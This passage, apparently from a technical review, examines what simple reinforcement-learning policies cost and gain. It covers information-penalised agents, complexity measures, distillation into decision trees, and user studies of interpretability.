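Psychologists use policy information to model the limits of human attention and memory, an approach called policy compression. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) asked 200 people to learn by trial and error which of three keys earned a reward for each of several pictures. People leaned towards the keys they pressed most often overall, even for pictures where another key was correct. This bias was stronger when several pictures shared a correct key,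 and people's policies carried less information under time pressure. Models without a penalty on policy information couldn't reproduce these results. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* found, in a different setting, that people's policies also carried less information as their surroundings became less predictable.

Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same limit to an agent while it learns. Their agent maximises

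$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] - \beta\, I(A;S)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ is the price of a unit of information. In practice, the algorithm keeps a running record of how often the agent takes each action and subtracts $\beta(\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \log p(a_t))$ from the reward at each step, where $p(a_t)$ comes from that record. Averaged over the agent's states and actions, the quantity in brackets is the policy information, so the agent pays extra for an action that it takes here but seldom takes elsewhere.

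The penalty doesn't necessarily produce a shorter rule. In the two-state example, if the right action earns 1, the wrong one earns 0 and the penalty is 0.3 per bit, an agent that always takes the same action scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. One that is always right scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and one that is right 90% of the time scores more than either, at 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.53 = 0.74. The penalty therefore favours a rule that gets some decisions wrong at random, and that rule takes slightly longer to write down than the perfect one.

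Wu and Sims tested their agent on two small grids, one where it had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole and one where it had to walk past a cliff. Larger penalties for using information led to lower returns. The agents still used information where mistakes had serious consequences, such as next to the holes and on the narrow path above the cliff. When Wu and Sims moved the agents through a series of 20 altered grids, those with a larger penalty lost less return at each change but ended up with a lower return on every grid. Their losses may have been smaller partly because they had less return to lose. At the largest penalties, some agents improved from one grid to the next, which Wu and Sims attribute to unfinished learning.

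On the 8 × 8 lake, every agent stored 256 numbers, one for each of four actions in each of 64 squares. The experiment therefore varied policy information but not parameter count. It supports a claim about agents that make less use of the state, but it did not test whether shorter rules are steadier.

### Dependence on feedback

A policy can also be simple in that it rarely needs to observe the state. The simplest policy by this measure is a fixed sequence of actions, known as open-loop control. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains agents of this kind and points out that they need no sensors and have to learn only one action per time step, instead of one for every state. The least simple policy checks the state before every action. *Lights out* (2023) considers agents between these extremes, which make one observation and then take several actions. This helps,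 for example, when the lights in a hallway go out but the way through it stays the same.

An example in Murphy's textbook shows how much feedback can increase an agent's reward. The agent chooses up or down twice. If it starts with down, it earns 20 whatever it does next. If it starts with up, it reaches one of two states at random. In one state, up earns 30 and down earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. An agent that must fix both choices in advance can expect only 15 from starting with up, so its best plan is to start with down and earn 20. An agent that sees which state it has reached before making its second choice can start with up and earn 30 every time.

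Engineers can test whether a trained policy depends on feedback by recording its actions and replaying them without feedback. *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake* (2025) applies this test to a controller that reduces drag on a blunt object by acting on the turbulent flow behind it. The replayed actions performed markedly worse, so the controller had been responding to the flow rather than just following a good rhythm it had learned.

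A policy can have policy information even when it doesn't need feedback. On a single Mountain Car trip, the one-line rule has a little under 1 bit, because it pushes left in some states and right in others. But replaying the same pushes from the same start without observing the state, as with the fixed list discussed earlier, reaches the flag just as fast, so the rule didn't need feedback on that trip.

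*Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) partly closes this gap by counting information over whole sequences of states. The agent is penalized for each bit it takes from an observation, except for what it could have predicted from its previous internal state and action. A policy that uses no bits behaves the same with its sensors switched off. A car's lane-keeping system might receive millions of bits from a camera but need only a few, and even fewer if it can predict where the car will be next. The agent can also use fewer bits by changing what it does. In the paper's example, a driver who stays well behind the car in front and doesn't overtake has less to watch.

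However, a policy that needs no feedback can still take many bits to describe. For example, a fixed list of 10,000 actions, each chosen by coin toss, doesn't depend on the state but takes about 10,000 bits to write down.

### Where the measures disagree

Suppose an agent sees ten random bits at each step, and takes one action if the number of ones is odd and the other if it is even. In Python the policy is `sum(bits) % 2`. Both actions are equally common and the bits fully determine the choice, so the policy information is 1 bit.

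The same policy needs a decision tree with $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves if each test reads one bit. Changing any one bit turns odd into even, so every path has to test all ten bits. *Spectral Norm of Symmetric Functions* (2012) notes that a complete tree of this kind can compute any function of its inputs, so no policy on ten bits needs more leaves than this one-line rule. *On the parity complexity measures of Boolean functions* (2010) studies trees that can test in a single step whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. A tree of that kind needs only one test and two leaves for this policy. A network with one layer of ten units can compute it with 121 parameters.

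The table compares this policy with four others that see the same ten bits.

| Policy | Description | Leaves in an ordinary tree | Policy information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the same action | One line | 1 | 0 bits |
| Toss a fair coin | One line | 1, if a leaf may hold odds | 0 bits |
| Copy the first bit | One line | 2 | 1 bit |
| Act on odd or even | One line | 1,024 | 1 bit |
| Follow a table filled in by coin tosses | About 1,024 bits | Hundreds | About 1 bit |

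Policy information gives copying a bit the same complexity as a table of 1,024 arbitrary entries, even though the table is much harder to memorise. Tree size rates the odd-or-even rule as at least as complex as the table. Description length comes closest to what most people would call simple here, but this depends on using a language that can express adding up bits briefly.

These measures differ enough that a result about one may not hold for another. If small trees fail to match a network on some task, a short program might still succeed. Similarly, short programs may not cope well with change even if agents with low policy information do, because a short program can use every bit of its input.

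### A score of zero for both order and chaos

Serfilippi, Franceschelli and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization*, borrow a definition of complexity from statistical physics. A perfect crystal is simple because it is completely ordered, and an ideal gas is simple because it is completely disordered. Anything in between counts as complex. For a policy in state *s* with *N* available actions, the measure is

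$$C(s) = \underbrace{-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)}_{\text{entropy}} \times \underbrace{\sum_a \left(\pi(a \mid s) - \frac{1}{N}\right)^2}_{\text{distance from uniform}}$$

A policy scores 0 if it gives one action a probability of 1, because its entropy is zero, or if it gives all actions equal probability, because its distance from uniform is zero. With two actions, an agent that picks one of them 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits and a distance of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so its score is 0.47 × 0.32 = 0.15.

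Counting coin-tossing as simple fits ordinary usage, since "toss a coin" is a short instruction, but counting every deterministic policy as simple does not. The formula looks at one state at a time, so any policy that always takes the same action in a given state scores 0, whatever pattern its choices make across states. All five policies in the table score 0, including the one with 1,024 arbitrary entries. A crystal is simple because it repeats the same arrangement everywhere, whereas a policy can be deterministic without repeating anything. The score also rises when an agent makes random mistakes, so an agent that follows the odd-or-even rule 90% of the time counts as more complex than one that follows it perfectly. Policy information ranks these two agents in the opposite order.

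The formula works better as a training aid. Standard methods often add a bonus for entropy so that the agent keeps trying different actions, but too large a bonus pushes the agent towards acting at random. Serfilippi and colleagues replace it with a bonus for *C*, which fades as the policy approaches either full randomness or full determinism. In CoinRun, a platform game where only a few of the 15 actions are useful, large entropy bonuses badly damaged learning, while the new bonus worked at every strength from 0.001 to 0.1. On harder games such as Asteroids, it matched or beat a well-tuned entropy bonus over a much wider range of strengths. Although the method rewards what it calls complexity, these results are not evidence for or against simple policies, because the benefit comes from better exploration during training.

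### Task difficulty is a separate matter

Policy information capacity is easily confused with policy information, but it gives one number for a whole task, so it can't be used to tell which of two policies for that task is simpler. In *Policy Information Capacity*, Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) give a network random weights, run it repeatedly without training, record its returns, and do the same with many other sets of weights. They then calculate the mutual information between the weights and the return, which is high if returns vary widely between networks but little between runs of the same network. In that case the agent's choices clearly affect its score, and the task should be easy to learn.

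A hard task can still have a simple policy. Opening a safe whose code is 0000000000 would count as very hard, because random networks would almost never do it, but the best policy is to press zero ten times.

The measure isn't always reliable, even for difficulty. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tested it on simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. It rated an arm with two joints as easier to control than an arm with one, contrary to control theory and the results of training. A variant based on how often random policies behave optimally rated tasks as easier when the agent was rewarded only for reaching the target than when it was also rewarded for getting closer. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that random guessing caused these results, because it works badly when good policies are rare.

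Hernández-Orallo defines the difficulty of a task as the description length of the shortest policy that achieves the highest possible return. He points out that this definition can overstate difficulty. In an illustrative plot, the best policy has a complexity of 30, but one with a complexity of 14 does almost as well, and most people would call such a task easier than 30 suggests. He therefore prefers to look at the returns available at every level of complexity, which also shows how much return a designer gives up by insisting on a shorter policy.

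## What is lost when a simple policy replaces a complicated one

A good short policy may exist but be hard to find, so any measurement of what a simple policy loses depends partly on the search method. Researchers mostly either train a network and distil it into something simpler, or train the simple form directly.

### Copying a teacher

Behaviour cloning is the most basic form of distillation. Engineers run the teacher, record every state it reaches and the action it takes there, and train the student to predict the action from the state. The student therefore learns only from states the teacher visits, but in use it has to act in the states its own actions lead to.

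Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, worked out how much loss this can cause. Suppose the student picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the teacher visits, an episode lasts *T* steps, and the loss on each step is at most 1. A cloned student's loss per episode can then exceed its teacher's by up to $T^2\epsilon$. With 1,000 steps and one error in 10,000 decisions, about one episode in ten contains a mistake. If the mistake comes early and the student never recovers, it can add nearly 1,000 to the loss, so the average added loss can approach 100. A program that labels 1,000 separate photographs with the same error rate gets 0.1 of them wrong on average, because one error doesn't lead to others.

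As a remedy, Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (dataset aggregation), the repeated relabelling and retraining mentioned earlier. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as behaviour cloning with an added loop, in which the student acts and the expert supplies corrections. After several rounds, engineers keep the student that does best in validation. The training states have to come from the student's own runs because its mistakes determine which situations it will need to handle. If a teacher balances a pole so well that it never leans far, recordings of the teacher will never show how to recover from a steep lean.

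With DAgger, the extra loss is at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the student's error rate in the states it visits, *T* is the length of the episode, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. In Mountain Car, *u* is a step or two, so the loss grows only in proportion to *T*. Beside a cliff, one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, so *u* is about as large as *T* and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

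Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address such critical states with a weighted version of DAgger called VIPER. It gives each recorded state the weight

$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the teacher's average return from state *s* onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is its average return if it first takes action *a*. The weight is therefore the amount that the worst possible action would cost. In each round, VIPER draws training examples with probability proportional to this weight and fits a decision tree to them with a standard algorithm. Suppose engineers have recorded 9,900 states where the worst action costs 1 and 100 states where it costs 500. The critical states make up 1% of the recording but about 83% of the weighted sample, so a tree with only a few tests will use most of them there.

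Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which the student that disagrees with its teacher less often performs far worse. A student that always goes left disagrees with the teacher in only a tiny share of the states it visits but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees far more often and comes within one point of the maximum return. On cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), a toy version of Pong and Atari Pong, VIPER's trees earned perfect scores with fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth as many as plain DAgger needed. The Atari tree received the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the screen image. Bastani and colleagues draw on earlier work suggesting that networks outperform simpler models mainly because they are easier to train, not because simpler models can't represent the same behaviour. If so, a good teacher removes much of the simpler models'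 disadvantage.

DAgger and VIPER both need a teacher that engineers can query in any state, so they can't work from a fixed set of records. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) fits a linear student to such a set and gives more weight to actions that were much better than the alternatives. In financial trading, its motivating example, it hardly matters most of the time whether the trader buys, and a few large price movements bring most of the profit. A linear policy can copy only part of what a network does, so it should copy the decisions in those few moments. The method beat ordinary cloning on some tasks, but the student still gets no examples from states that only its own mistakes would reach.

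### Training the simple form directly

Distillation trains a student to agree with its teacher, but the small tree that agrees best isn't always the one that gets the most reward. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) show this in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, using a grid of four cells with the goal at the bottom right. A tree with one test solves the grid by going right in the left column and down otherwise. In the goal cell, all actions give the same reward, so a perfect teacher may go left there. A student with only two leaves can't copy all three of that teacher's actions, and distillation often returns a worse tree. When the teacher broke such ties at random, the distillation algorithm VIPER almost always found the best tree.

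Training the tree directly on the reward avoids this problem, but brings back the difficulty that a tree's output changes in jumps. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) measured how much return softened trees like those of Silva and colleagues lose when converted to ordinary trees. On cart-pole, softened trees earned the maximum return of 500 before conversion and 128 afterwards.

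Marton and colleagues' own method, SYMPOL, always uses real yes-or-no tests when the agent acts. To calculate how to adjust the tree, it treats each test's answer as if it changed smoothly with the threshold, which gives an approximate slope to follow. Training is still delicate, because changing a test near the top of the tree changes which situations reach the tests below it. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience before each update as training goes on. It also uses a full-sized network to estimate returns during training, but the finished policy is only the tree.

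The table gives average returns for a network, a SYMPOL tree and a tree that Marton and colleagues distilled from the network. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes and the distilled trees about 290.

| Task | Network | SYMPOL tree | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −72 | −80 | −75 |
| Mountain Car with adjustable force | 95 | 94 | 96 |
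| Pendulum (swinging up and balancing) | −191 | −323 | −854 |
| Lunar Lander | 241 | −57 | −150 |

On the first three tasks the choice makes little difference. SYMPOL's tree for Mountain Car mostly follows the hand-written rule. On Pendulum, direct training recovers most of what distillation loses. On Lunar Lander, where 200 counts as solving the task, both trees fall short. Marton and colleagues used a simplified VIPER without the weights, after finding that the full version did no better with trees this small. In one of their grid worlds with lava, a SYMPOL tree scored 0.95 and the network 0.76. They think trees suit such tasks because the agent observes categories like "wall" and "lava", which yes-or-no tests separate easily.

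*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) instead trains trees by making their construction part of the task. The agent can take ordinary actions or perform tests such as "is *x* at most 1?" Each test narrows the possible range of one variable, and each ordinary action resets all the ranges to their full width. A policy that depends only on these ranges is a decision tree, with the tests as branches and the ordinary actions as leaves. The designer sets a reward for each test to encourage smaller or larger trees. An ordinary reinforcement-learning method can then, in principle, find the best compromise between size and return.

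Kohler and colleagues explain why this rarely works. The policy can't be given the state directly, because then it wouldn't need to test anything, so it can't distinguish between states at the start of a decision. How good a first move is depends on which states the agent tends to be in, which depends on the policy's other choices. Correcting one choice can therefore make the estimates for the others less accurate. Researchers have long known that learning with such partial observation is hard.

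Kohler and colleagues trained each of several algorithms 10,000 times on the four-cell grid. None of them found the one-test tree often, and the most common result was a tree with no tests, which always takes the same action. In a second experiment with many different training settings, Q-learning found the best tree in 3% of runs, but it solved the grid in 50% of runs when it could observe the state. Kohler and colleagues also tried a task in which the next state is random whatever the agent does, so the hidden part of the state no longer complicates learning. The algorithms consistently found the right tree for this task, which is good evidence that partial observation caused the earlier failures.

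*Iterative Bounding MDPs* reports smaller trees and higher rewards than imitation, but when Kohler and colleagues repeated its cart-pole experiment, imitation did better. They recommend either distillation or directly training trees whose shape the designer fixes in advance. SYMPOL does the latter. It treats the tree's tests as adjustable parts of the policy instead of as actions, so the agent trains on the ordinary task with the whole state available. The 3% therefore comes from one way of training trees and doesn't show that good small trees are rare.

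### Forty thousand distilled policies

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, measured what is lost in distillation across many tasks. The teachers were trained networks from a public collection. The students were linear policies, ordinary decision trees, trees whose tests can combine several numbers, and small neural networks, in 15 variants. Repeated runs with different distillation methods and amounts of data produced about 40,000 students, of which some 35,000 were for classic control tasks such as Mountain Car and Lunar Lander, 5,000 for simulated robots, and 400 for Atari games. In the Atari games, students received a list of objects and their positions, which another program had already extracted from the screen.

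To compare such different forms, Kohler and colleagues rewrote each policy as plain Python that carries out one operation after another, a step they call unfolding. Without this step, a policy's running time mostly reflects the software library that it calls, and they found that trees of very different sizes got nearly the same score. One of their illustrations is a linear policy for Mountain Car with position *x* and velocity *v*:

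| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969*x* − 30.830*v* + 0.575 |
| Don't push | −0.205*x* + 22.592*v* − 0.63 |
| Push right | −0.763*x* + 8.237*v* + 0.054 |

This policy has the same form and length as the hand-written table with nine numbers, but it is clearly harder to understand, because it takes some algebra to see what it does. Pushing right scores higher than pushing left when *v* is above 0.044*x* + 0.013. So at position −0.5, the policy pushes right even if the car is rolling left, as long as it is rolling slower than about 0.009. It also stops pushing when the car is moving right fast enough.

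Kohler and colleagues then measured two proxies for simulatability. The running time of the unfolded code stands for the work of calculating one action by hand, and its size in bytes stands for the work of reading the whole policy. For a tree, these correspond roughly to its depth and its number of leaves. Trees were simpler than networks by running time, but some networks were simpler by size than trees with a similar number of parameters. Both results fit what earlier researchers had found or argued about human readers, although this study did not test any people.

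On classic control tasks, students almost always matched their teachers. On the simulated robots and Atari games, the average student did worse than its teacher, even with the best distillation method. Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger in every comparison Kohler and colleagues made between the two, as Ross and colleagues' analysis predicts. The weighted method gave the best results on Atari.

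No kind of policy was best on every task. Small networks tended to get the highest returns on classic control, and trees on Atari. Kohler and colleagues found that the best compromise between return and simplicity was a small network on Lunar Lander and a tree on Pong, under either measure of simplicity. A designer who decides in advance to use only trees, or only linear policies, will therefore lose more return than necessary on some tasks.

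Making a student simpler didn't always lower its return. On Lunar Lander, students could be made simpler up to a point without losing return. On Pong, only students above a certain level of simplicity solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that a limit on complexity can stop a student from fitting accidental details of its training data. This result compares students with one another, so the larger ones may have done worse partly because they were harder to fit with the same amount of data.

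The number of values the agent observes was the best predictor of how complex a good student had to be. It accounted for 81% of the predictive importance for running time and 36% for size, while the number of possible actions accounted for about 2% or less. Fairly simple students solved Pong, which has 20 observed values, and HalfCheetah, a running robot with 17. None solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. But only 400 of the students played Atari games, so the failure on Seaquest is weak evidence that no short policy exists for it.

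### Where the loss becomes large

The more recent *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) shows how the loss changes when the tree can be much bigger. It uses the distillation method from *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* and allows each tree up to 1,024 leaves. The table gives average returns and the number of observed values, which comes from Kohler and colleagues' study.

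| Task | Observed numbers | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 | −101 | −102 |
| Pendulum | 3 | −174 | −207 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot | 6 | −84 | −86 |
| Swimmer (simulated robot) | 8 | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar Lander with adjustable thrust | 8 | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (simulated robot) | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

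The loss is small on tasks with up to eight observed numbers, but on the two robots with 17, the tree keeps only about half the return. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on leaves is the cause. If each test compares one number with a threshold, a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves can test at most 10 of the 17 numbers before choosing an action. Each leaf also gives one fixed set of forces for the six motors, whereas a network can vary the forces gradually.

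These figures also qualify the 2025 study's success on HalfCheetah. The study counted a score of 3,000 as solving the task, which is about a third of the network's score in the table.

Part of the tree's loss on these robots comes from choosing the wrong simple form, so the loss doesn't show that the robots need complicated policies. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear policies solved simulated robot tasks. A linear policy for HalfCheetah needs 17 weights for each of six motors, or 102 in total, plus perhaps six constants. It has far fewer parts than a tree with 1,024 leaves and can vary the forces smoothly.

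On the standard version of Lunar Lander, the tree scored 233 and its teacher only 149. Ringer and Tokic think the teacher may have been overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. But 149 is a poor score for a network. Marton and colleagues' network averaged 241, slightly more than this tree. The result is useful to someone with a weak teacher, but it isn't evidence that trees can beat the best networks.

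Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their most successful method runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node, and removes the nodes it visits least. It then runs the smaller tree and keeps the change only if the return hasn't fallen too far. This check matters because a rarely visited node may handle an emergency. On most tasks, the return declined slowly as the tree shrank and then dropped sharply. On cart-pole, a tree with six leaves still did as well as a larger one.

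The results for Lunar Lander with adjustable thrust are less regular. The full tree of 1,024 leaves scored 236, a version with 126 leaves scored 164, and one with 32 leaves scored 206. The standard deviations across episodes were roughly 90 to 150, so some of the differences between these trees are probably noise. Even so, the 32-leaf tree scored far higher than SYMPOL's trees of similar size, which scored −57. The two scores come from different versions of the task, but they suggest that a good small tree for landing exists and that direct training did not find it.

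A larger tree may perform only slightly better, as in Mountain Car. The distilled tree stopped growing at 340 leaves even when Ringer and Tokic allowed 2,048, and it reaches the flag in about 102 steps. The hand-written tree, with two leaves, takes about 120. A designer could reasonably accept about 18 more steps to use a tree with two leaves instead of 340.

### The price in applied work

In real applications, engineers can measure the loss in money. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) studies a 370-megawatt offshore wind farm in Belgium. The farm commits to a schedule a day ahead and pays or receives an imbalance price when its output differs from that schedule. If the grid has too much electricity, the price can turn negative, and the farm saves money by reducing its output. Deciding when to do this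 is difficult because the grid operator settles the price only at the end of each 15-minute period, and a farm this large can change the price by its own actions.

The teacher is a network with two layers of 256 units. The main student adds up simple effects of the inputs *z*, which include the latest price estimate and the minute within the period:

$$a = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(z_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(z_i, z_j)$$

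Here *a* is how far the farm should depart from its schedule. Each $f_i$ is a curve that engineers can plot, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map. The full version has five curves and ten maps. Bruninx and colleagues used expert advice to reduce it to one curve and six maps whose effects a market specialist could justify to the grid operator. They also gave more weight to decisions with more money at stake, much as VIPER does.

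| Controller | Imbalance cost (€ per megawatt per 15 minutes) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | – |
| Two price thresholds, common in industry | 1.47 | 54% |
| Distilled tree, depth 2 | 1.21 | 62% |
| Distilled tree, depth 3 | 0.75 | 77% |
| One curve and six maps, weighted | 0.58 | 82% |
| Five curves and ten maps | 0.36 | 89% |
| Network | 0.21 | 93% |

Even a rule with two thresholds achieves more than half the possible saving. Choosing the justifiable student over the network costs €0.37 per megawatt every 15 minutes. For the whole farm, that is about €4.8 million a year if the six test months were typical. Most of this loss comes from removing effects that the experts couldn't justify, since the student with all the curves and maps nearly matches the network. The justifiable student would still save about €11.5 million a year compared with the industry's thresholds.

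The student achieves this without copying the teacher network closely. Its actions account for only 57% of the variation in the network's actions. Giving the valuable decisions more weight left that figure unchanged but lowered costs by almost 8%, from €0.63 to €0.58. These results come from a simulator that uses real measurements and the Belgian pricing formula, and nobody has yet run the controller on the farm.

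Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested distilled rules on live equipment, an indoor 5G mobile network with 14 phones. One task was to divide radio capacity among three kinds of traffic, and the other was to decide when a phone should switch to another cell. The students earned 78% and 87% of their teachers' rewards. For traffic that can't tolerate delay, the share of capacity depends on a score such as

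$$1.74c_1 + 1.26c_1^2 + 0.62c_1c_2 - 0.74c_3$$

where $c_1$ is the strain on that traffic, $c_2$ is the load and $c_3$ is the signal quality. One of the switching rules tells a phone to change cells if the other cell's signal is better by more than 0.12 and its load is below 0.47.

The readability of these rules depends on the quantities $c_1$, $c_2$ and so on, which learned encoders calculate from the raw measurements. An operator who reads the formulas therefore still has to trust the encoders. Without the encoders, the reward on the capacity task fell from 78% to 58% of the teacher's, and a plain decision tree on the raw measurements did worse than the formulas despite having almost ten times as many parts. When Lu and colleagues kept the encoders but replaced the formulas with a small network, the reward rose to 87%, so the formulas account for about 9 of the 22 percentage points lost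 relative to the teacher.

Phones also fell short of their target speed less often under the student (3.6% of cases) than under its teacher (7.4%). This advantage comes from a separate safety layer that corrects forbidden actions and replaces risky ones with actions that worked before in similar conditions. Without the layer, the student's rate rose to 17.6%. Engineers could put a similar layer around the teacher, so the lower rate is not a benefit of simplicity.

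A student can also match its teacher's return and still be worse. In their master's seminar project, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), Al-Tamari and Kadour distilled a network that balances a pole on a simulated cart into a tree of depth 7. While recording the teacher, they added random noise to its actions so that the data would include recoveries from near-falls. They also gave the tree a combined measure of the pole's angle and speed, so it didn't need a long series of separate tests on the two. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 trials, matching the network's perfect return.

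But the tree can choose only from a fixed set of forces, one for each leaf. The network applies small, smooth corrections, whereas the tree keeps switching rapidly between pushing one way and the other. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this jerky control could cause severe wear on a real machine. The reward counts only how many steps the pole stays up, so it doesn't penalize the jerkiness. They suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter, but this would also delay the tree's reactions, and they haven't tested whether the pole would stay up with the filter.

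## Whether simple policies are easier to understand and verify

A designer who gives up some return for a simpler policy usually wants one that people can check. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. Lipton points out that this could mean either following the calculation for one input or grasping the whole model.

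### One decision or the whole policy

A full decision tree of depth 10 has 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves. A person can follow one decision by working through ten tests, which takes under a minute at five seconds each. Reading every test once at the same speed takes about 85 minutes, and few people could then remember enough to say what the policy does in general. Ringer and Tokic allowed their trees for simulated robots to grow to this size. An engineer could check why such a robot moved a leg at a given moment, but could hardly tell from reading the tree whether the robot would ever fall over.

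Lipton therefore denies that trees, rule lists or linear models are interpretable in themselves. A deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact network. For example, the odd-or-even policy on ten bits needs a tree with 1,024 leaves but a network with only 121 parameters. Limiting a tree's depth makes it easier to trace and to take in as a whole, because a tree of depth *d* has at most $2^d$ leaves. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of prediction models, limits the depth of its trees for this reason. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so most people could memorize it.

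A reader can work through a policy's calculations without understanding it if the numbers mean nothing to them. Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input and parameter has an intuitive meaning. "Is the velocity above −0.0005?" meets this standard, unlike a threshold on an unnamed quantity. Even the weight on a named input can be misread. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the model also receives signs of old age or weak immunity. Someone who reads the weight as the effect of the vaccine could therefore get it backwards.

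### What people manage to do

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. For each policy, participants had to work out what the agent would do in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was. They rated the tree and the rule list higher than the network and finished faster with them. These differences were statistically significant despite the small sample.

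The network in this study was much easier to work through than a real one. Silva and colleagues had reduced its weights to simple values and removed the nonlinear functions between its layers, to spare participants a frustrating calculation. Without those functions, layers of weighted sums are equivalent to a single one, so participants were in effect comparing a tree with a linear policy spread over several layers. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. The study is good evidence that people prefer tracing a small tree, but its main results are ratings and times, which don't show whether people made fewer mistakes.

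The largest experiments tested predictions, not policies. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. Some people saw a model with two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) and others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's formula and half saw only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same rounded predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the model was presented.

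In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's prediction best, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected. Those who saw the eight-input formula, which is short by machine learning standards, did worst, behind even people who saw no formula.

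Being able to predict the model's output didn't improve people's decisions. For ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-input model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-input model did, although both groups would have done better by accepting their model's predictions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom, however unusual the combination, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

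People who saw the formula probably did worse because it took up their attention. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and those who saw the formula no longer did worse. In a fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Those with the formula again did worse if they saw no warning, but there was no clear difference among participants who saw it. The problem therefore seems fairly easy to fix, but people who read the formula did not notice the unusual combination by themselves.

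Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, however, found the flaw by reading the formula. They saw that it put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms and designed the test apartments to exploit this. They had time and were looking for faults, whereas their participants were trying to get through a series of estimates. This suggests that a readable policy helps an inspector before deployment more than an operator who must catch its errors as they happen. An operator may need a separate alarm for unusual states, which engineers could add to a network as well as to a simple policy.

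Two recent studies asked people to work out which action a tree would take in four states of the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man* and to rate how much they trusted the tree. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, recruited 50. Participants didn't trace any other kind of policy, so neither study can show that trees are easier to follow than other policies.

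The inputs to these trees are 16 unnamed numbers that a network calculates from the screen. For one of the 2026 study's questions, the 2025 tree first checks whether feature 12 (6,892.513) is at most 14,173.283, then whether feature 4 (765.015) is at most 2,304.729, and then whether feature 2 (6,187.522) is at most 6,694.608. All three are, so the agent takes action 7. A person can answer correctly just by comparing numbers, without learning whether the agent is chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost. Both teams acknowledge that the features lack meaning.

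It is also unclear which tree the 50 participants saw. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, which the 2025 tree tests, but the worked example for the 2026 tree tests features 13, 7 and 11. The published 2026 trees are also cut to three levels for legibility, while the reported game scores come from the full trees. Someone who studies a shortened tree is therefore reading an explanation of the policy that plays the game rather than the policy itself, which Rudin warns about.

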